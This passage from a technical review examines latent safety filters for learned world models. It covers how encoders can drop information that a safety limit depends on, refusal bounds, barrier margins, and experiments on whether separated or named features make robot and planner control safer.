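| Task | True positions: success, collisions | Images: success, collisions |
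|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 62%, 48% | 54%, 56% |
| Wiping | 15%, 18% | 6%, 58% |

True positions helped, especially with collisions during wiping. But the robot still collided in almost half the grasping episodes, so knowing exact positions did not make the learned safety value reliable.

The quantity subject to the limit is also not enough to determine whether a state is recoverable, as with the cart at 1.70 m. In the car experiments, the limit applied only to position, but whether the car could avoid the obstacle also depended on its heading.

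Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of removing such information from a filter. Their projector kept features related to position and dropped the heading. When the filter used these projected features instead of the full latent states to represent both the current state and the limit, the share of starting states from which it stayed safe fell from 92.4% to 50.4%.

A named feature should therefore supply l(z), while V(z) uses the whole latent state. For the cart, that state must include speed, the movement of any person nearby, and anything that affects braking, such as a wet track. If the encoder maps a recoverable and an unrecoverable situation to the same latent state, no filter can distinguish them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much extra caution the filter needs as a result.

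## When the latent state omits what the limit depends on

Suppose the cart's track is sometimes wet, which halves its braking strength, and the latent state contains position and speed but nothing about the track. The cart is at 1.2 m, moving at 1.0 m/s, and the planner proposes braking at 1 m/s² for one step. On a dry track, the cart can then stop at 1.95 m. On a wet track, it will reach 2.07 m however hard it brakes afterwards.

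A safety filter receives the same latent state and proposed action in both cases, so it makes the same decision. If it accepts the action, the cart breaks the limit on the wet track, and if it rejects the action, it interferes unnecessarily on the dry one. A wider margin or a better classifier can change which mistake the filter makes, but cannot prevent both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* for any rule that depends only on the latent state and the action.

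### Missing from the picture or dropped by the encoder

If the water doesn't show up in the camera's pictures, the wet and dry tracks look identical, and any encoder will give them the same latent state. Distinguishing them then requires another source of information, such as a moisture sensor. But if the wet track visibly shines and the encoder discards the shine, a better encoder could keep it.

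Wang and colleagues point out that earlier observations may also contain the missing information. For example, the cart may have slowed less than expected the last time it braked. An encoder that uses these observations could detect this, though its memory may be out of date once the track dries.

An encoder trained to predict well can still discard information that a controller needs. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the two losses that LeWorldModel uses. The proof concerns systems in which some quantities settle by themselves, while others, such as the lean of a balanced pole, grow unless the controller corrects them. If the quantities that settle evolve independently of those that grow, an encoder can keep only the ones that settle and still predict its own latent states perfectly. It can also rescale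 these latent states to follow a Gaussian distribution, which minimises the loss that prevents collapse. No controller that receives only these latent states can stabilise the system.

Their remedy is to train another network to reconstruct a whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. In a linear system with sufficiently varied actions, perfect reconstruction means the encoder has kept everything the actions can change within that number of steps. This guarantee does not cover a fixed obstacle, because the agent's actions do not move it.

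### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy built two tasks for a real robot arm in which a colour camera misses information needed for safety. In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The image doesn't reliably show whether the wax is already too hot, a problem they call an estimation gap. In the second, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera shows a spill once it has happened but not whether the bottle is full, so the model cannot reliably predict a spill, which they call a prediction gap.

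The wax task also had an infrared camera, and the bottle task had a touch sensor on the gripper. With both sensors, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of them. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one, while the model with touch did so only once.

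In a simulated version of the heating task, a vehicle starts in a hot region and must leave before it overheats, but the colour camera shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in the hot region, because the camera never showed an overheated vehicle there. A filter that also had infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

To measure an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes:

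information share = 1 − H(Y | X) ÷ H(Y),

where Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", X is the observation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A model that always answers "safe" has an information share of zero, however high its accuracy. They estimate the share by training a linear probe on the encoder's output.

| Sensor | Wax: information share, accuracy | Rice: information share, accuracy |
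|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 22%, 87% | 96%, 99% |
| Infrared or touch | 80%, 97% | 22%, 84% |
| Both | 85%, 98% | 97%, 99% |

For the wax, the gap is much clearer in the information share than in accuracy. But we can't tell from a low share alone whether the picture lacks the information, the encoder dropped it, or a linear probe can't extract it.

For the rice, the camera scores 96% because it shows spills that have already happened. Kim and colleagues therefore also test whether 16-step rollouts predict the correct safety label. Over all test cases, the models with and without touch have almost the same F1 (0.991 and 0.988), but in the few cases where they disagree, the camera-only model is right a quarter of the time.

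### Two remedies and what they cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The robot then needed no infrared camera during operation, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The information share did not improve, at 15%, but the F1 score of the rollouts rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The model that received both kinds of image scored 0.99.

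The extra training seems to have taught the filter what to do but not when. Assuming infrared brightness rises evenly with temperature over the camera's range of 57 to 77 °C, the filter with both cameras intervened at about 71 °C on average, close to the limit. The filter trained to reconstruct infrared pictures intervened at about 67 °C on average, with nearly three times as much variation.

For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills to choose the predicted risk at which a backup policy takes over. To accept at most 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill, they needed a risk threshold of 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. Each model then spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the model with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the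 camera-only model in 18%. The camera-only model had to refuse most harmless pours to reach the same spill rate because it had less information.

### Counting the refusals that a latent state forces

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure this effect from a log of actions labelled by their outcomes. They group similar cases, each a latent state paired with an action, into cells, because an encoder almost never gives two pictures exactly the same latent state. The overlap is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

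Suppose a log contains 100 safe cases and 10 unsafe ones:

| Cell | Safe cases | Unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

Cells B and C contain 50 of the 100 safe cases, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must refuse every unsafe case has to refuse B and C, including their 50 safe cases. Accepting B would allow 30 of those safe cases but also two unsafe ones.

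The same counting proves the general case. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe cases. A filter that accepts no unsafe case must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, so the number of safe cases it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. Dividing this sum by the total number of safe cases gives the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The bound does not apply to a classifier that can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size, because larger cells mix more cases, so it is most useful for comparing latent states at the same resolution.

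### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian made that comparison in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal and a block appears in a random place. The block is visible in the camera images but isn't included in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it rejects them. A set of pushes is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

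They tested three designs, all with the same planner:

- The planner's latent state comes from a world model trained without safety labels. Only the classifier on top of it learns from the labels.
- The jointly trained latent state comes from a similar world model, with an extra loss for predicting the safety labels.
- The separate safety encoder learns only from safety-related labels and produces 20 numbers, while the other two latent states have 192. The planner continues to use the original world model.

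They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The first four rows of the table come from recorded actions and constructed scenes, and the last three come from runs with the planner.

| Measure | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
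| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder therefore let the filter prevent most contacts without lowering the success rate.

The scene pairs show most clearly what each encoder drops. The two scenes in each of the 600 pairs have the same ball position, speed and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The two scenes were practically identical in the planner's latent state, and the planner's filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The separate encoder detected the block from the same pictures, so the world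 model's encoder must have dropped it. That world model used Toso and colleagues' action-reconstruction loss, which did not prevent this because the ball's movements reveal little about a block it has not touched.

Calibration held the filter on the planner's latent state to its 2% target over all unsafe actions, but not for every kind of unsafe action. The filter accepted 15% of the block hazards, which are actions that are unsafe only because of the block.

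The form in which a latent state presents information evidently matters, as well as what the state omits. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian also trained the same small classifier on the true positions and speeds of the ball and block. It rejected 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% with the safety encoder, although the true state omits nothing. When the planner ran with this true-state filter, however, it reached 74% of the goals, and only 3% of the runs ended in any contact.

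The separate encoder still had by far the lowest overlap when they halved or doubled the number of groups of latent states. But all the results come from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. The separate encoder's filter also let more runs end at a wall than the other two learned filters did, perhaps partly because the others stopped the ball so often. They left 61% and 68% of runs unfinished, compared with 22% for the separate encoder's filter. In the planner runs, the separate encoder's filter used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions instead of 16%.

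The best latent state also had no named features. The experiment supports giving the safety check its own representation, but does not show that this representation has to be interpretable.

### Guarantees that carry over to the real system

A proof that every predicted latent state is safe is useful only if it also covers the real system. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, show when it does. They treat a latent state as safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it. A barrier function φ then has to keep the system inside this set, with a margin for errors in the latent dynamics:

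margin = Lγ ÷ α.

Here γ is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the latent state, L is how steeply φ can change, and α is the rate in the barrier rule, which lets φ fall no faster than αφ.

In their example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart, and a disturbance can push them together at up to 1 unit per second. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforces a distance of 5. If the gap shrinks to 4.5, the barrier rule requires the controller to widen it at 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit per second. That cancels the worst disturbance, so the gap shrinks no further.

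The latent state in this example contains the vehicles' relative position, which determines the distance between them. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, add a second margin for encoders that lose some of the information the limit depends on. This margin, D, is the furthest that true safety can fall below a reference value among the real states that share a latent state. If φ is no higher than the true safety of the reference state, then

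true safety ≥ −(Lγ ÷ α + D).

For instance, if an encoder rounds the cart's position down to a multiple of 0.2 m, the cart may be almost 0.2 m further along than its latent state indicates. With another 0.1 m for model error, the planner would have to enforce a limit of 1.7 m to protect the real limit of 2.0 m. The planner must still be able to satisfy the barrier rule at the stricter limit.

D is finite if differences in the missing quantity decay on their own and the quantity has a bounded effect on safety. But Mootz and colleagues construct a system for which no margin is enough, because the latent state contains no information about the missing quantity, which grows uncorrected and can make the system arbitrarily unsafe. If the quantity's effect on safety were bounded, a cautious guarantee would still be possible.

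They give a similar example with a cart that balances a pole, using an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Two runs produced identical latent states throughout, but one cart left its track after 1.8 s and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 s. The latent model made no prediction errors, so a monitor that compares predicted and observed latent states would have detected neither failure.

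Mootz and colleagues then trained 30 pairs of encoders that compressed the system's four quantities into two numbers. One encoder in each pair had an extra loss that made the cart's position readable by a linear probe. This reduced the probe's error from 14 cm to 0.6 cm. The median estimate of D fell from the equivalent of about 1.6 m to 6 cm, on a track that extends 2 m to either side of its centre.

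The estimated margins still allowed a guarantee on some part of the track for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra loss, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that passed a basic driving test. The latent dynamics errors did not reveal this difference and were, on average, slightly larger for the encoders with the extra loss.

This is the strongest support here for making the restricted quantity readable, but it concerns what one can guarantee rather than how the cart behaved. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track. The experiment did not produce a guarantee, because the encoders received the true state instead of pictures and the margins were estimates from recorded runs.

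A single fixed margin may also suit some limits and not others. *From Points to Sets* (2026) checks the whole set of latent states that could correspond to an uncertain real state. In simulated flights of a quadrotor carrying a hanging load through a gate, this method avoided collisions in all five attempts, compared with two for a fixed margin and one for checking a single latent state. The margin needed varied up to 12-fold between limits. Better sensors would shrink the set of possible latent states but would not recover differences that the encoder erases.

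### What a readable list can reveal

If the cart's latent state contains only "position" and "speed", someone who knows that wet tracks lengthen the stopping distance can see that it omits the track's condition. They can then add a sensor or set a stricter limit for the worst case. If the state were 192 unnamed numbers, they couldn't tell by looking at them that anything was missing.

Kim and colleagues distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. If an engineer includes temperature in a hand-written state, the robot can work with a range of possible temperatures even when it has no thermometer. A learned latent state may contain nothing that corresponds to temperature, so the robot has no such range to work with. Naming the features can turn an unknown unknown into a known unknown, but only if someone realises that temperature matters. The diagnostic tests have a similar limitation.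 The scene pairs revealed the missing block because the experimenters knew to move it, and the information share requires examples of the violation.

Readable features can sometimes expose unexpected problems. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained game-playing agents whose decisions pass through named concepts, including relations between objects. The named concepts helped them find and fix a previously unknown misalignment in Pong. However, it is easier to find an error in how an agent uses the listed concepts than to notice that a concept is missing.

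Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a test for missing concepts. They imagine a traveller who describes every location by its distances to the North and South Poles and expects one to rise when the other falls. Going underground shortens both distances, which the traveller can't explain without adding depth as a concept. The test searches unnamed features extracted from a larger model for one whose relations to two named concepts contradict the relation between those concepts. The resulting score was significantly higher in 50 simulations where depth affected both distances than in 50 where it affected neither.

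Parisini and colleagues tested this on classification, not planning. For a safety limit, the comparison would have to focus on features that help predict violations, and a person would still have to work out what a suspicious feature means. The test also works only if the larger model's features contain the missing quantity. It could reveal an unnamed feature that tracks the wet surface, but it could not help if the encoder had already discarded that information.

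## Tests of whether separated features make planning safer

To test directly whether separated features make planning safer, researchers would give several world models the same planner and safety limit, change only how the models represent the world, and count real violations. In the maze experiment by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, the safest encoder had no named features, but none of the encoders compared was designed to separate features. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues decoded positions from an ordinary latent state. Madapathi's *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) reports the most direct test so far, on small artificial systems.

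### A planner that can defer

Each system has 10 or 20 variables, and the next value of each one depends on the current values of a few others:

next value = tanh(weighted sum of its causes) + noise.

The tanh function keeps the first term between −1 and 1. An action sets one variable to a chosen value, and the effect spreads to other variables in later steps. Madapathi generated five random systems with 10 variables and two with 20, and trained the models on 10,000 steps from each system.

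In every system, the variable with the most direct and indirect causes must stay below a threshold for three steps. The planner receives six actions and simulates each one. It discards any action that it predicts will cause the variable to reach the threshold, then picks the remaining action that most improves a separate goal variable. If no action is left, it defers. Each system has 300 test episodes, and in a quarter of them no action is safe, so the planner should defer.

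Some systems are harder than others even with a perfect model, so Madapathi compared each planner with two references. The oracle simulates actions with the true equations, though it starts from a noisy observation like the other planners. The no-model planner predicts that nothing will change. If v is a planner's violation rate, its normalised excess is

(v − v_oracle) ÷ (v_no-model − v_oracle).

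A planner that scores 0 violates the limits as often as the oracle, and one that scores 1 violates them as often as a no-model planner, which ignores the effects of actions. In one system, the violation rates were 3.7% for the oracle, 37.7% for the no-model planner and 7.6% for the best learned model, which therefore scored (7.6 − 3.7) ÷ (37.7 − 3.7), or 0.11.

Madapathi's model, AC-LSCM, predicts each variable with its own small network and learns which other variables each prediction depends on. One version works directly on the observed variables, and another first encodes them into latent features. The three baselines (a variational autoencoder, a recurrent network and a small transformer) don't have this per-variable structure. Madapathi also tested models with a correction that overwrites the predicted value of any variable the action sets, so that the models get the action's direct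 effect right. All the planners check the predicted values of observed variables against the threshold.

### Better results with observed variables

The table shows normalised excess violations. During training, each action set only one variable, so actions on two variables were new to every model.

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
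|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Observed variables, all links kept | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Best baseline, corrected | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Latent features | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Latent features, corrected | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The model that used observed variables had the lowest score in every column. In the first column, its lead over the best baseline could be due to chance, since it was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The evidence is stronger for the new two-variable actions, where it was safer than each baseline in at least 13 of 15 pairs. The results for 20 variables come from only two systems.

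The models differ less in raw violation rates than in normalised scores. For single-variable actions in the 10-variable systems, the raw rates average 14.0% for the observed-variable model, 15.1% for the best baseline and 8.6% for the oracle. In the 20-variable systems, the averages are 18.1%, 19.5% and 11.2%.

In the second row of the table, each variable has its own network, but the model keeps every possible link between variables. This version did about as well as the best baseline in three of the four columns, so with 10,000 training steps, most of the advantage seems to come from learning which variables affect which, rather than from separation alone. With only 500 steps, the model had not yet removed any links but still scored 0.29 on two-variable actions, compared with about 0.37 for the best corrected baseline. Separation may therefore help more when data are scarce.

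### Why the latent version did worse

The latent version has as many features as variables. When an action sets variable 3, the model sets latent feature 3, but nothing in training makes that feature correspond to variable 3.

Suppose the cart is at p = 1.2 m with v = 1.0 m/s, and its latent features are (p + v)/√2 and (p − v)/√2. An outside action stops the cart by setting v, the second variable, to 0. If the model sets the second feature to 0 instead, the latent state describes a cart at 1.1 m still moving at 1.1 m/s. Training can partly compensate for such mistakes because the model learns to reproduce the recorded effects of actions one step later. According to Madapathi, learning these one-step effects is not enough to simulate several steps after a new action.

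The effect of the correction supports this explanation. In the 10-variable systems, it halved the latent version's score from 0.68 to 0.34, within the range of the corrected baselines. In the 20-variable systems, the corrected latent version was still worse than all the baselines. The latent version also learned the wrong links, making 7.9 errors on average in systems with 8 to 15 true links, while the version with observed variables made none.

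However, a latent model can do well in this test. Madapathi trained one that kept all its links and also learned from pairs of outcomes. Each pair showed what happened after one action and what would have happened after another with the same noise. The model scored 0.20 in the 10-variable systems, compared with 0.25 for the observed-variable model trained on the same pairs. A simulator can easily supply such pairs, but a real robot can't repeat a moment with identical noise.

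The experiment leaves an important gap for the 2022 proposal because it did not test whether an encoder trained to separate features, like the one by Kooi and colleagues, would make a planner safer. The successful version received variables that were already separate and named, and the latent version had no loss designed to match its features to those variables.

### A withdrawn claim and a useful rerun

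The first version of Madapathi's study reported a violation rate of 0.5% for the causal model and 18% for a transformer, a 36-fold difference. Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. The causal model had learned no links between variables in any run, and the task did not need any, because each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. The unsafe actions also used values between 1.6 and 2.5, while the training values never went beyond 1.5. When Madapathi moved the threshold so that all the values fell within the training range, the transformer's violation rate dropped from 15.6% to 2.0%.

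The rerun also compared applying the limit to a raw latent feature with applying it to the observed variables after decoding them from the latent state. With the limit on the latent feature, the violation rate was 24% for the variational autoencoder and 50% for the recurrent network, and neither model deferred in any of the episodes where it should have. With the limit on the decoded variables, both models had no violations and always deferred correctly.

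This result is more relevant to latent state constraints than the 36-fold claim. It shows how badly a limit can fail when someone assumes, without checking, that a feature represents a quantity. But it supports decoding as much as separation, because decoding fixed the problem without changing the latent features.

The setting also favours the causal model. The systems are small, their equations have the form that the model assumes, and the observations are noisy copies of the true variables rather than images. Madapathi excluded actions whose true outcomes came within 0.1 of a threshold, which removed many of the cases where small prediction errors matter most. The planner used no safety margin, and Madapathi notes that a margin based on calibrated uncertainty might change the ranking of the models.

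### Other tests related to safety

Andreoni and colleagues tested named concepts in a game where stepping on lava ends the episode. Their planner searches for actions that make a written goal as true as possible, and the goal can include a rule such as "never on lava". The planner scores this rule by taking either the smallest of its truth values across the steps or their product. If ten predicted states each satisfy the rule to degree 0.95, the first method gives 0.95 and the second gives 0.60.

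Planning with the method was more robust than planning with LeWorldModel, but the method also had complete, correct rules of movement, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from the named features.

*REINS* (2026) tested a driving planner that combines learned dynamics, safety rules and a language model's suggestions about which factors depend on which. Without those suggestions, the collision rate rose by 31–46%. When the planner assumed constant velocities instead of using the learned dynamics, collisions rose by 49% on a motorway and 48% at an intersection. These results agree with Madapathi's finding that knowing the links between variables helps. But none of the versions mixed the features together, so the experiment does not measure the effect of separating them.

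*CRRL* (2026) used a causal model to rank the actions a simulated car could take to recover from trouble. In one comparison, all the cars had trained with the model, but only some kept using it while driving. Those cars had slightly fewer collisions in some scenarios, but collision numbers were largely similar overall. In two scenarios, cars that used the model made 28–39% fewer recovery attempts than cars that cycled through a fixed set of recovery actions.

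Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, trained a model to recognise named safety facts in images of real robots. A person writes rules such as "a fragile cup is unsafe near the edge of a table", and the training labels show only whether a scene satisfies each rule. If the model gives "fragile" a value of 0.9 and "near the edge" a value of 0.8, it multiplies them to score the combination 0.72. Training adjusts the individual values so that the rules' results match the labels. The experiments test how well the model recognises and explains violations and how well the learned facts transfer to new tasks, but not whether a robot that uses them acts more safely.

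### Does separation improve planning at all?

Many more experiments measure reward, task success or prediction error. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner can fail even when its world model predicts physical results correctly, for example because the planner has no safety objective. These experiments can therefore show whether separating features makes planning more capable, but not whether it reduces safety violations.

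*DWM* (2026) separates changes caused by the agent from changes that happen regardless of its actions, much as Kooi and colleagues' two partitions do. In three tasks that included changes of the second kind, planning success rose from 32.0% to 44.0%, from 60.0% to 70.7%, and from 60.0% to 76.7%. Removing either of the two losses that created the separation reduced the benefit. The separation did no harm on three ordinary tasks.

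In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, the successor to *Iso-Dream*, a similar split gave a simulated car an average return of about 60. Denoised MDP, which also separates features but doesn't predict future values of the uncontrollable ones, reached 25, and a world model without the split reached 10. As with Iso-Dream's results, these returns don't show which agent crashed least. In some training runs, the original Iso-Dream failed to separate the features and almost all the useful information ended up in the controllable branch, so the later version added a loss to prevent this.

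Other studies separate objects instead of individual quantities. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) divided each picture into slots, which are groups of numbers that should each describe one object. They took encoders from different stages of training and gave each the same kind of predictor and planner. In a block-pushing task, planning success rose with two measures of how cleanly the slots separated objects (correlations of 0.96 and 0.94), though the gains levelled off once separation was good. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the gains levelled off early, partly because the measures depended mostly on the large arm and very little on the small cube. The same problem would arise with a safety limit on a small object.

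The encoders from later stages may also have contained more useful information, so the correlations do not isolate the effect of separation. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the colours of objects, the slot model kept most of its success, but so did a model without slots that used similar pretrained image features. They concluded that the pretrained features were probably the main source of this robustness. All the models failed when an object's shape changed, which also changed how the object moved on contact.

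*Slot-MPC* (2026) reports that its slots used 99% fewer numbers than a representation that divides the picture into patches, which made planning more efficient. A slot still contains many numbers, so a person would need a probe or another decoder to set a limit in metres.

### Separation scores and the information they hide

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) compared an encoder's disentanglement score with how quickly a planning agent learned. The score is high when encoders trained from different starting points find the same features, apart from their order and sign. The agent tended to learn to sort shapes by colour faster with higher-scoring encoders (rank correlation 0.56 across 30 encoders). The experiment measured the number of steps needed to reach 90% success, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the final plans.

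A larger study did check whether the amount of information in the latent state could explain such a link. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies for a robot finger that had to reach or push an object. In the reaching task, policies with more disentangled encoders did slightly better on cube colours that were new to the policy. This link disappeared when they compared only encoders from which a small network could read the joint angles and the cube's position, rotation and colour equally well.

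Disentanglement itself therefore did not seem to help these agents. A better predictor of success was whether the small network could still recover the true quantities after the same kind of change in the pictures. Checking this takes only a few labelled images. The agents had no world model, and the study measured reward, so it does not show whether separation helps a planner obey a limit. But any future test needs the same control, since a more separated encoder may do better only because it contains more information.

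A Radboud University thesis, *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Disentangling the Latent Representation of the Environment*, reports that a network predicted future latent states more accurately when the features were less entangled. The thesis used 45 autoencoders trained on falling boxes, with no agent or actions. The encoders often left the moving boxes out of the latent state, especially when training pushed harder to separate features. Such a state is easy to predict, so lower prediction error may not have meant a better model of the scene.

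### Why readable features are not enough to predict success

Planning may fail even when probes can read the true state well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working versions of a world model on block pushing. Linear probes explained 89–90% of the variation in the state for all four, but planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. Maes and colleagues found that, in a two-room task, their model matched or beat a rival on every probe measure but planned less successfully.

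*ATM* (2026) suggests that planning success depends partly on how clearly the change in latent state differs between actions. If braking and coasting produce almost the same change, the planner can't choose reliably between them, even if a probe reads the current position accurately. Across the tested models, planning success tracked how well the action could be identified from the real latent change much more closely than it tracked prediction error.

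Klindt and colleagues found that control became more efficient as the latent state came closer to a linear function of the true factors. For 30 pairs of starting and target positions of a simulated arm, control with their best encoder was statistically indistinguishable from control with the true joint angles. But their planner moved in a straight line through the latent state, and a straight line stays straight when the latent state is rotated. The test therefore could not detect whether rotation had mixed the factors across coordinates, which would make a limit on one coordinate fail.

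### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described above varies how well an encoder separates features in images, while holding the planner and the available information fixed, and counts how often a limit is violated. CausalDreamer improved reward, and Balloch tested whether named concepts help an agent adapt to change.

Kooi and colleagues' random mazes would suit a first test. One could forbid part of each maze and train encoders with and without the losses that separate position from walls. A probe should recover position equally well from both. The same planner could then keep the agent out of the forbidden area using a single feature, a probe or a failure classifier, with the same number of labels and the same margin calibration procedure for each method.

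If one method violated the limit in 5% of episodes and another in 3%, a test would need about 1,500 independent episodes per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Repeating the training would also matter, because a method can separate the features in one run and fail to in the next.
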